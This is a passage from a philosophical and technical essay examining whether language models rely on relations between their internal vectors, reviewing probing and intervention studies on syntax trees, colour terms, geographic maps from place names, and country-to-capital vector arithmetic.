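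### Changing the tree inside the model

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) altered the probed structure and observed the effect on the model's output. They gave BERT ambiguous sentences with a missing word, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling." The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both of them, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They took BERT's vectors for the sentence at one layer and changed them by gradient descent until a probe's output matched the tree for one of the two readings. Then they ran the remaining layers on the changed vectors.

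When Tucker and colleagues used a three-layer distance probe, edits towards the "were" tree raised the probability of plural verbs more than edits towards the "was" tree did, at layers 4 to 21 of BERT. Edits made with the depth probe had no consistent effect. Neither kind of edit had a consistent effect on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. They conclude that the original BERT uses a distance-based representation of grammar.

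The experiment shows that BERT uses grammatical information in its vectors, but not that it uses the distances between them, because the edits also changed what each vector indicates by itself. For instance, the vector for "boy" might indicate whether the word is part of a longer phrase, and a later layer may have responded to that alone.

The depth edits may have failed because BERT stores grammatical information redundantly, as Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* Either half of a word's 768 numbers carried nearly as much information about its depth as the whole vector did (2.2 and 2.6 nats, a unit of information, against 2.7). A probe may rely on one copy while the model relies on the other, and an edit made with that probe then has no effect even though the model uses the information. To prevent this, the researchers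 hid a random part of the vector from the probe at each training step, so that it had to learn from all the copies. With these probes, depth edits changed BERT's predictions as well, and the question-answering model also responded. The depth probe reads one vector at a time, so the contrast between depth and distance had been the main reason to think that BERT used distances in particular. These results suggest that the contrast came at least partly from the probes.

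A more direct test would shift all the word vectors by the same small amount, as in the test suggested above for similarity judgements. If the later layers used only the distances, the predictions should stay the same.

Other interventions are open to the same objection. Eisape and colleagues also used their probes to alter GPT-2's vectors and steer its behaviour, which shows use of the information but doesn't isolate a distance. Two more recent studies, *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), don't aim at distances at all. Both use a method that learns a single direction a, of length 1, and replaces a vector b with

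$$b+(s\cdot a-b\cdot a)\,a$$

where s is the vector at the same place when the model processes a slightly different sentence. The edit gives b the value that s has along a and leaves the rest of b alone. *Causal Drawbridges* adds a relative of the control task, by learning a second direction from the same sentences with the labels reversed. Interventions like these can show precisely which information a model uses and where, but it is information in one vector.

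Chen and Chin's intervention concerns distances more directly. They ran a model on a question like "What did she expect him to eat?" and replaced its vector for "expect", at an early layer, with the one for "think" from a matching question. The later layers could then change the vectors for the other words. They predicted that "him" and "eat" would move closer together under the probe while "what" and "him" moved apart, and that the opposite replacement would do the reverse. All four changes came out as predicted in 8 of the 13 models. Because the words of the question never changed, its length and wording can't explain the result. The experiment shows that the verb's vector influences the distances, but it doesn't show that they influence anything else, and Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on them.

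If distances helped models with grammar, we might expect models with more accurate distances to be better at it. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), including Manning, who helped invent the structural probe, tested this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They measured grammatical ability by how often a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than a slightly different incorrect one. The structural probe's score explained only about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant. In some of the hardest tests, they also checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Whether it had found the link matched whether the model preferred the correct sentence only 40–60% of the time.

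This is evidence against success relevance, but it isn't decisive, because Agarwal and colleagues compared scores without altering any vectors, and their probes may have relied on copies of the information that the models don't use. Their result does mean that a good probe score isn't a sign that the distances help the models.

### The Polar Probe

A structural probe says how far apart two words are in the tree, but not how they are related. The Polar Probe, which *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) introduced for grammar, adds the kind of relation. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, extend it from grammar to situations that a text describes. The probe computes

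$$\delta_{ij}=B(h_i-h_j)$$

for two things i and j in the text. The length of $\delta_{ij}$ indicates whether they are directly related, and its direction indicates how. Training finds B together with a typical direction $p_r$ for each relation r. Suppose a text says that a ball is to the left of a plane and below a shirt. Ideally the probe would put the ball at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1). The ball is then 1 unit from each of the others, which are 1.41 units from each other, and the two relations point in different directions.

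The texts came from five domains: variables ordered by size, objects on a grid, people who help or follow one another, family trees and metro maps. Related things tend to appear close together in a text, which could have skewed the probe's results. The researchers therefore ended each text with a list of all the things in a fixed order, and read the vectors from that list. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between the probe's distances and the true ones reached about 0.8, and the score for the kind of relation reached 0.5 to 0.7. With random weights, both were near zero. Scores also rose during the training of OLMo-7B, and with model size in the Pythia family.

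The probe's scores fell as the number of things in a text grew. In the metro maps and the social scenes, adding just two could cut the score for the kind of relation by more than half. Giving the things new names also lowered the scores considerably. Family trees and metro maps don't fit into flat space, so the probe can match them only in small neighbourhoods. It is also unclear whether the metric belongs to the model or to the probe, because when the researchers left out B and used the model's own distances, they could hardly tell which things were related.

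In an intervention, the researchers asked Llama questions such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" They translated a typical direction back into the model's own space and added a multiple of it to the vector for the correct answer. In the middle layers, this raised the correct answer's probability, and subtracting the direction lowered it, so the model evidently responds to these directions. But because the edit changed only one vector, it altered both what that vector represents by itself and its difference from the vector for y. Adding the same amount to the vector for y would have kept the difference fixed and helped to show which of these changes affected the answer.

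A model could answer the questions without comparing vectors, because each text states every direct relation and the model could go back to the sentence that mentions y. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that when the probe was wrong about the kind of relation, which it reads from direction, Llama tended to give the correct answer a lower score. They found no such link for errors in distance.

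## Colours and places in language models trained on text

In the Polar Probe study, the relations that the probe recovered were stated in the input texts. Language models also produce vectors whose relations match facts that the input doesn't mention, such as that turquoise looks more like blue than like orange, or that Lyon is nearer to Geneva than to Warsaw. A model trained only on text can only have learned these relations from the way people write. Its vectors may therefore match colours and places merely because they match patterns of word use.

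### Colour terms and colours

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared colour words in BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with the colours people use them for. In the survey that supplied the colours, 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. The researchers located the chips in CIELAB, a colour space with axes for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. For each of the 18 most common terms, they averaged the positions of the chips given that name. Distances in CIELAB correspond to how different two colours look to people.

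To get vectors for the terms, they put each one into the same 366 sentences, built on patterns such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the results. They then ran a similarity analysis scored by Kendall's τ, which checks how often two tables agree about which of two pairs is more alike:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreements}-\text{disagreements}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

The best layer of BERT scored 0.24 and the best layer of ELECTRA 0.23. A score of 0.24 means that the model and the colour space agree on about 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. This is a modest match, though statistically significant even with only 18 terms. FastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to surround it, scored almost as high (0.23) without running any network over the sentences.

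The researchers also fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB. After they subtracted its score on a control task with shuffled colours, the map explained 76% of the variation for BERT and 78% for ELECTRA, against 70–72% for fastText and simple counts of neighbouring words. These scores are much higher than the similarity scores, partly because the map can stretch some directions and ignore others, as the matrix B can in Hewitt and Manning's probe. They show that an observer can recover the colours from the vectors, while the similarity scores describe the models' own distances.

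The match also depended on how people use the words. Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well, and terms that more often modify a noun matched it better. People blind from birth also know a lot about which colours are similar, as Abdou and colleagues point out, so language evidently carries some of this structure.

Newer and larger models have not matched CIELAB more closely. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) studied models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using colour descriptions in several languages. The similarities between colours in the models matched those in CIELAB with a score of 0 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. The match was closest in the early to middle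 layers and fell sharply towards the output. Descriptions of the same colours in two languages matched each other better, with scores of 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language rather than of colour perception.

They also report that linear probes classify colours with 96.7% accuracy in the layers where the match with CIELAB peaks, and present this as evidence that the geometry matters functionally. But the probes are separate from the language models, whose later layers may not use this information.

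### A map of the world from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama-2 and Pythia models. They recorded the vector at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from it. They used the same method to predict the years in which historical figures died, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the dates of news headlines. The language models were already trained, and Gurnee and Tegmark trained only the probes, so any map in the vectors is a result of ordinary training on text. Williams's summary mistakenly says that they trained the language models on texts about places and events.

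The probes' scores are R² values, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, Llama-2 70B, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for years of death and 0.36 for places within New York City. More flexible, non-linear probes did little better. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

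Gurnee and Tegmark warn that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it, and they also doubt whether the map is in the model. Suppose a model gives Spanish places the vector (1, 0, 0), French places (0, 1, 0) and Polish places (0, 0, 1). Any two places in different countries are then 1.41 apart, so the distances don't show which countries are close to each other. But a probe whose weights are −4, 2 and 19, the longitudes of the middles of the three countries, will give every place roughly the right longitude. The model would represent only which country a place is in, and the probe would have learned the geography from its labelled examples.

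A probe like this could not locate Poland without Polish places in its training examples, since nothing would fix the third weight. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time. With Llama-2 70B, when no country was left out, 7% of the other places' predictions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. For places in a country left out of training, this rose to 16%, still well below the 50% expected by chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has learned something spatial, since the model might instead have features for regions larger than a country.

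This worry is serious because knowing only a location's country is enough for a very high score. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated that placing every location at the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes. When he left out whole continents, predictions from Llama-2 7B were worse than guessing the average. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) doesn't resolve this worry, since it recovered approximate locations from inputs that already named the country, such as "Manhattan, United States".

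Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity tracks place or date. They held the activity of one neuron that tracks release dates in Llama-2 7B at various values while the model completed sentences about famous works, each ending "was written in 19". Changing the neuron's activity could change the decade that the model predicted for every work they tried. So the model responds to a signal about dates, but this signal concerns one work at a time. The experiment gives no reason to think that the model compares the dates of two works.

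### The map in the word statistics

Both the colours and the map may be by-products of word statistics, as Williams warns. Barenholtz tested how far word use alone can go, by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with fixed word vectors. GloVe, one of the methods he used, computes a single vector for each word from the words that occur near it, and he averaged these vectors over the words in a name. Wikipedia2Vec gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, so it doesn't confuse places that share a name. Neither method processes the name in context. These are his results for the places and people that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector:

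| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | Correlation with latitude within countries | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 | 0.82 |

A probe can estimate a place's longitude from the fixed vectors because many ordinary words are associated with particular regions. Names of places further east have GloVe vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue".

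Llama-2 clearly does better than the fixed vectors, though Barenholtz finds that most of its advantage over GloVe comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. After he removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, a new probe still partly recovered the order of places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what GloVe could predict, these fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Barenholtz doesn't claim to know whether the model has a richer record of word use than GloVe or something more like a map.

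Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word use should produce a map in the first place. Some methods for computing word vectors make the dot product of two vectors approximate how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose that for place names this depends only on the distance $d_{ij}$ between the places, through some function C. If the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce C exactly, then

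$$\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2=w_i\cdot w_i+w_j\cdot w_j-2\,w_i\cdot w_j=2\,\big(C(0)-C(d_{ij})\big)$$

Let C be 1 at 0 km, 0.8 at 50 km and 0.2 at 500 km. The squared distance between the vectors is then 0.4 for places 50 km apart and 1.6 for places 500 km apart. As long as people mention places together less often the further apart they are, places that are further apart will have vectors that are further apart.

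The same reasoning predicts a circle for the months and a curved line for the years of history, and Karkada and colleagues found both in word vectors and in large language models. When they deleted every record of two months occurring together from the Wikipedia statistics, the vectors for the months still formed a circle in the right order, because so many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August".

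This supports Williams's suspicion, since the map appears before anything uses it and in systems that only record word use. It also makes his contrast between text and world less sharp. The seasons affect what people write about, and their influence on thousands of words keeps the months in a circle. A model that captures these statistics well therefore also captures the order of the seasons. On Shea's account, however, this common origin doesn't settle what the vectors represent. If the model does well only because its vectors match word use, their match with the world is not the unmediated explanation that Shea requires.

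### Warsaw, Kraków and what counts as success

We can't say which match explains a model's success until we know what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, hardly anyone has heard about it, and nobody retrains the model. The model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but does as well as before if its task is to predict what people will write.

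Williams chooses between these tasks by how the model was trained, following Shea's idea that success is whatever helped to establish a behaviour. A frog snaps at small dark things in the air, but this habit lasted because the things were usually food, so a frog that catches something inedible has failed. In pre-training, the first stage of a language model's training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights according to the probability it gave to the actual next token. This rewards predicting a falsehood that people often write as much as predicting a truth. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of predicting text.

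Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, sometimes with instructions to prefer those that are helpful, honest and harmless. A second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the rest of the training. Williams argues that an answer can lose a comparison because it is false, so giving true answers becomes part of the task. After the move to Kraków, answering "Warsaw" would still count as a success for a model that had only been pre-trained, but as a failure for one trained on human feedback.

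Checking which token comes next is different from judging what an answer means, but people reward answers they believe to be true, which isn't quite the same as rewarding true ones. If the raters in Williams's story hadn't heard about Kraków either, they would prefer "Warsaw", and training would reinforce the mistake. Williams sets truth aside in pre-training because it only correlates with what drives the training, and the same objection seems to apply when the raters' approval drives it.

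If a causal chain from the facts to the feedback is enough to make truth part of a model's task, then pre-training makes it part of the task too. Raters may approve of "Warsaw" because Warsaw had long been the capital, just as frogs snap at dark specks because the specks were food, but people also wrote "Warsaw" in the training texts because it was the capital. Perhaps the best defence of Williams is that raters can look an answer up, whereas nothing in pre-training depends on whether a sentence is true. Truth would then be part of a model's task to the extent that its raters checked the answers.

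On Shea's account, an artefact's task can also depend on what its designers intended. A company that builds a model to answer questions about geography may give it the task of answering correctly, even if the model is trained only to predict text. Williams's distinction between the two kinds of model is therefore less sharp on Shea's account than it seems.

A model whose only task is prediction might still use facts about the world to make its predictions. Williams gives the example of a text by someone who is bad at geography. To continue it, a model could start from the real capital and then work out a plausible mistake. An experimenter can use a model's training history to decide how to score its answers, but has to intervene to find out which match the model relies on.

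### Pushing a city away from its coordinates

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened in roughly this way on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each prompt was a city's name followed by "is located in the country of". At layer 12 they changed the vector for the name's last token in 80 small steps, so that a probe's reading moved either towards the city's true coordinates or away from them, and then ran the remaining layers.

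| Effect on the model's answers | Towards the true coordinates | Away from them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country ranked first | +0.18 percentage points | −49.59 percentage points |
| Correct country among the top five | +0.35 percentage points | −69.84 percentage points |
| Average change in the correct country's score before conversion to a probability | +0.0118 | −9.25 |

Pushing the vectors away from the truth left the model almost unable to name the country, while pushing them towards it made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do. But both success rates fell to nearly zero, so the model must have started with only about half of the countries right. If it used the coordinates that the probe reads to work out the country, correcting them might have been expected to fix more of the wrong answers. Perhaps most of the coordinates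 were already good and the mistakes arose in later layers.

Another explanation is that the two pushes differed greatly in size. Suppose the probe is linear, the loss is squared error, and each step changes the remaining error by a tenth. Then 80 steps towards the truth shrink an error of 1 degree to 0.0002 degrees, while 80 steps in the opposite direction increase it to about 2,000 degrees, which is outside the range of coordinates on Earth. (The imbalance would be smaller with another loss that Chen and colleagues tried, based on distance over the globe.) A vector so far from any that the later layers received in training might ruin the answer, whatever those layers normally do with the location information in it.

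A suitable control is to push the vectors equally far in random directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which alters the direction that separates one language from another inside a model, scales its random pushes to exactly the length of the deliberate ones. Chen and colleagues tried random noise in a related experiment, and it made no difference. But in that experiment the country was predicted by a classifier they had trained on the model's last layer, and they don't report testing random noise on the model's own prediction of the next word.

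In a more specific test in the related experiment, moving Tokyo's vector towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered them for Japan and China, though not by enough to change its answer. General damage would be unlikely to favour South America, so this is better evidence that information about location in the middle layers affects later layers.

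One of Williams's two reservations about the study is that Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the true country. GPT-Neo was not trained on human feedback, so by his argument they should have counted an answer as correct if it was the most probable continuation. This probably matters little, because the true country will usually also be the most likely word after "Paris is located in the country of".

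His other reservation is more damaging. The researchers altered only the match between the vectors and the map. To show that the model relies on this match, they would also have to alter the match between the vectors and word use, and compare the effects. Barenholtz's results strengthen this objection. If a coordinate probe mostly detects which country a place belongs to, then pushing a city's vector away from its coordinates also pushes it away from the words associated with its country, and the model may have relied only on those word associations.

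### Position and distance change together

Even if the map were the right thing to alter, the experiment would not show that the model uses distances between places, because it changed positions and distances at once, as the edits to BERT's word vectors did. Each of Chen and colleagues' prompts also contained just one city, so the model had no second city's vector to compare with the first.

Other interventions on spatial information also do not show whether a model uses the relations between embeddings. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), replacing activations in the middle layers reliably shifted a model's answers to spatial problems, although the study describes the model's spatial representations as fragmented and "weakly integrated into decision-making". *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) added directions such as "right" to the last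 token's vector just before the model said where an object was, and concluded that the model uses its representation of space. But adding a direction at that point may simply make the word "right" more likely, and it changes one vector rather than a relation between the vectors for two objects.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model must use distances between vectors to answer questions about distances between cities. Park trained small transformers from scratch on questions about 5,075 real cities, each identified only by a number. Some models learned only to give the distance between two cities, and their vectors formed thread-like shapes. Others learned only to give angles, and their vectors spread out into a sheet more like a map. Both kinds became accurate at their own task. So a model can compute distances between cities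 from vectors that don't lie at corresponding distances from one another, and a map-like arrangement can develop in a model that was not trained to give distances.

To separate position from distance, an experimenter needs questions about several places at once. Lyon is at about 5 degrees east, Geneva at 6 and Warsaw at 21. The model could answer one question about Lyon alone and another about all three, while the experimenter moves their vectors along the direction that a probe reads as longitude. If it answers the second question by comparing the vectors, the results should be as follows:

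| Change to the vectors | Which country is Lyon in? | Is Lyon nearer to Geneva or to Warsaw? |
|---|---|---|
| None | France | Geneva |
| Lyon alone moves 16 degrees east | no longer France | Warsaw |
| All three move 40 degrees west | none, since they are now in the Atlantic | Geneva |

The last row is the most important because adding the same longitude to every place changes all the positions but none of the differences between them. This shift also preserves distances on the ground, because it only turns the globe; adding the same latitude would not preserve them. If the model instead worked out which country each city was in and then recalled which countries were neighbours, moving the cities into the Atlantic should disrupt both answers. If it only remembered that people often mention Lyon and Geneva together, without using their coordinates, its answer to the second question should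 remain "Geneva" in every row.

A failure in the last row would be hard to interpret, because a move of 40 degrees might do general damage. The experimenter should start with smaller moves, and would need to compare the results with those of random moves of the same length. Normalisation also rescales each vector after the move, so a common shift may have some effect even on a model that uses differences. But if the model got Lyon's country wrong and still identified the nearer city correctly, that would be hard to explain unless the model compares vectors.

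That would show sensitivity to the relation but leave open Williams's question about text and world. To answer it, he proposes a form of Shea's test, which tightens and loosens a match. The experimenter needs cases where word use and the facts diverge, as they presumably do for London and New York, which people mention together far more often than their distance would suggest. One version of the intervention would move such pairs of vectors to the separation that the map implies, and another to the separation that Karkada and colleagues' formula predicts from how often the names occur together. Tightening the match that the model relies on should improve its answers more than tightening the other, with answers scored by probability or by truth depending on the model's task.

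## Capital cities found by adding a vector

Distance is one relation between two embeddings. Another is the offset, the vector from one to the other. In some language models, the offset from "France" to "Paris" resembles the one from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and at least one model seems to find a country's capital by adding a vector. Offsets are therefore a promising place to look for a relation that a model itself uses.

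### King, man, woman and queen

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took the word vectors from a language model and found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came very close to "queen". They answered questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing

$$y=x_b-x_a+x_c$$

and choosing the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to y. On 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", their best vectors gave the right answer almost 40% of the time. Guessing would succeed in a small fraction of 1% of cases.

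Mikolov and colleagues, rather than the model, did this addition and subtraction after the model had been trained to predict the next word.

Researchers also leave the words in the question out of the search, as Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues mention in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), because the nearest word is often one of them. Suppose "man" is (4, 1), "woman" is (4, 3), "king" is (1, 4) and "queen" is (2, 6). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" is (1, 6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with "king" and 0.988 with "queen", so the answer would be "king". When Linzen (2016) let the search return the words in the question in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was c in 93% of cases and b in 5%. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, report that accuracy on a standard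 set of analogies fell from 74% to 21% without the exclusion, with answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king".

Even with the exclusion, a correct answer isn't always due to the offset. Linzen found that for plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the singular was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was 90% on questions that went from a well-known capital to its country but 53% in the other direction, although reversing a question only changes the sign of the offset.

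### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for arithmetic that a model does by itself. They focused on GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. Their prompts contained a question about one country's capital, the answer, and then the same question about another country, such as Poland.

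In a transformer, attention heads and feed-forward blocks change the vector at a position by adding something to it. Merullo and colleagues applied the output matrix after every layer, not only at the end, to see which word the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In one run the top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The switch came when the feed-forward block of layer 19 added its output, which they call $o_{\text{city}}$:

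$$x_{\text{Poland}}+o_{\text{city}}=x_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

Here $x_{\text{Poland}}$ is the vector at the last position just before the addition, and $x_{\text{Warsaw}}$ is the vector just after it.

Merullo and colleagues then copied $o_{\text{city}}$ from this single run on Poland and tried it on prompts unrelated to capitals. One prompt repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before another "China". They replaced the output of the feed-forward block in each of the last six layers with the copied vector, and the model's top word became "Beijing".

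They did the same with a vector that capitalises a word and another that puts a verb into the past tense, and they tried all three vectors on a second set of words as well:

| Task | Right answer came first | No real effect | No real effect, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital city | 21.3% | about 37% | about 20% (US states) |
| Small letter to capital letter | 53.5% | about 4% | about 5% (words other than colours) |
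| Present tense to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% | about 22% (irregular verbs) |

The average position of the right capital city, calculated from reciprocals (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on), improved from about 10th to about 3rd. First places dominate this kind of average, which makes the result look better than 21.3% does. The capitals that didn't come first averaged only about 6th or 7th by the same measure. When the vector had no effect, the top word usually remained the country. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT2-Medium had never firmly linked some rarely mentioned countries to their capitals.

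The mechanism has other limits. Using the vector in only one layer raised the right answer's rank but didn't bring it to the top. In the larger model GPT-J, the procedure worked well for capital letters but only weakly for capital cities. Merullo and colleagues also found no sign of the mechanism where several inputs share an answer, as with countries and their official languages. This makes sense, because adding a fixed vector can't lead from both "Argentina" and "Mexico" to exactly the same point unless the two countries have the same vector. When the prompt stated that Warsaw was the capital, the switch from country to city disappeared, and the model apparently copied the answer through its attention heads.

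The experiment shows that the vector added by the feed-forward blocks can turn the representation of a country into that of its capital, and that a vector taken from one run can do this in another. But the model may not add the same vector every time it is asked about a capital, since a substitute can work without being identical to what it replaces.

### Two ways to get the vector

Williams treats this study as a hint of what evidence for causal sensitivity to a relation between vectors would look like. He then extends the mechanism, "somewhat speculatively" in his words. Suppose the prompt gives France and Paris as its example. Perhaps the model computes the offset between the vectors for these two words and moves from "Poland" by the same amount:

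$$x_{\text{Poland}}+(x_{\text{Paris}}-x_{\text{France}})$$

If so, a relation between two vectors affects the model's answer. Williams admits it is unclear how a transformer would do the subtraction. He suggests attention might bring the two vectors together and a later feed-forward block separate them again and compute their difference, but he leaves this to future research.

Merullo and colleagues showed that the network adds a vector, but they didn't show that this vector comes from a subtraction. A feed-forward block could have learned to produce $o_{\text{city}}$ whenever its input indicates a country and a question about capitals. The network would then not use the offset between "France" and "Paris" to answer the question about Poland.

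Another of their results favours this simpler account. When they asked GPT2-Medium for the capital of Poland without giving an example, it replied with a full sentence, "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". The prompt contained no other country and capital from which the model could take an offset. The example seems to matter more for the form of the answer. Without one, the model immediately gave the name of the capital, as the test required, in only 5.6% of cases, and inserting $o_{\text{city}}$ raised this to 33.0%. The model evidently doesn't need an offset to find the capital, though it might still use one when the prompt contains an example.

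### A step in a computation

Even if the simpler account is right, adding $o_{\text{city}}$ still takes the model from a country's vector to its capital's vector. Does the addition then represent the relation between them?

Shea considers a general version of this question. Any useful computation turns some vehicles into others, and these steps tend to match relations in the world. For instance, the visual system uses signals about colour and motion at many small points to produce a signal about how a whole surface is moving. This works because certain patterns of colour indicate that the points belong to the same surface. Shea argues that the step does not represent this fact, since "a computational step is not itself a structural representation". The step is useful only if the fact holds, and one could say the system represents the fact implicitly. But the fact has no vehicle of its own,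 so no other step can take it as input.

The same applies to the capitals. If the vector for "Poland" is (1, 4) and $o_{\text{city}}$ is (1, 2), the next layer receives their sum, (2, 6). It would receive the same input if the vector had been (0, 5) and the block had added (2, 1). The sum doesn't determine how far the vector moved or in which direction, so later layers at that position are not sensitive to the offset between the vector before the addition and the vector after it.

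A defender of Williams could point to the rat. Shea holds that when one place cell activates another, this represents that two places are near each other, and the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" looks much the same. The step is also systematic, since one vector works for many countries. But the rat's choice of route depends on how many links a sequence contains, so each link affects more than whether the next cell becomes active. In GPT2-Medium, as far as the experiment shows, the step matters only because it produces "Warsaw". This difference is fairly narrow, and a model that had to count or compare such steps would be much more like the rat.

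There is a better argument that offsets matter. One vector can serve for both Poland and China only because the offsets from countries to capitals are alike, so this regularity helps to explain the model's success. Unlike the order of distances, it also survives any stretch of the space. If two offsets are equal, multiplying all the vectors by a matrix A leaves them equal, because

$$A x_{\text{Paris}}-A x_{\text{France}}=A(x_{\text{Paris}}-x_{\text{France}})$$

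and the same goes for Warsaw and Poland.

The regularity is present in other models too. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) picked out 80 attention heads in Llama-2-7b that copy the meanings of words. They used the combined weights of these heads to transform the word vectors, and then did the arithmetic themselves. Sums such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" gave the right word 80% of the time with the transformed vectors, against 47% with the original ones. The search covered only the words in the task, but it did not exclude the words in the question, so this result is less open to Linzen's main criticism.

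But a model can benefit from such a regularity without responding to any offset, just as bees benefit from the regular differences between dances without responding to those differences. A feed-forward block that adds $o_{\text{city}}$ processes one country at a time, so the vectors may be only an organised sign system.

### Vectors that stand for a relation

Later research suggests another possibility, that a model has a separate vector for the relation itself. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J lists of examples, such as words with their opposites. They found ten attention heads with a strong effect on whether the model continued the pattern. For each task, they averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts, then added the averages together to get what they call a function vector. For countries that GPT-J got right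 when it had ten examples, adding the function vector for capitals to a prompt that contained only the country produced the right city 83.2% of the time. After the words "When you think of Netherlands," the model normally mentioned tulips, but with the function vector it mentioned Amsterdam.

A function vector can't be a simple offset between words. Todd and colleagues' vector for opposites worked in 48.2% of cases, but no single offset v could lead from "hot" to "cold" and also from "cold" to "hot", since

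$$x_{\text{hot}}+v=x_{\text{cold}}\quad\text{and}\quad x_{\text{cold}}+v=x_{\text{hot}}$$

together imply that v is zero. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers. Todd and colleagues conclude that they trigger a non-linear computation in the layers that follow, whereas $o_{\text{city}}$ acts directly on the answer.

A model can also form a vector for a relation without being given example pairs. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) used prompts that name the relation, such as "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". They copied the vectors at the last position from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another country and a different relation. When they copied the layers up to a cutoff between the 9th and the 17th, the model named the capital of the new prompt's country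 88.3% of the time, so the copied vectors carried "capital of" without the original country. When they included later layers, the model nearly always named the original country's capital.

Function vectors seem to represent more than relations. According to *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), vectors from French examples of a task also push larger models towards answering in French, and vectors from multiple-choice questions make an opening bracket more likely. The paper describes a different kind of vector whose effects depend less on prompt format. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes another way to find function vectors, by selecting the heads whose outputs on a task differ most from their usual outputs.

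If a function vector represents the relation between countries and capitals, the representation is the vector itself, not a relation between embeddings. A map can show that Cardiff is 65 km from Swansea by the gap between two dots or by a printed label that reads "65 km". Only the gap is a structural representation, and a function vector is more like the label. Finding a function vector is evidence that a model has information about a relation and uses it, but not that the offset between "France" and "Paris" represents anything.

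### Moving the example

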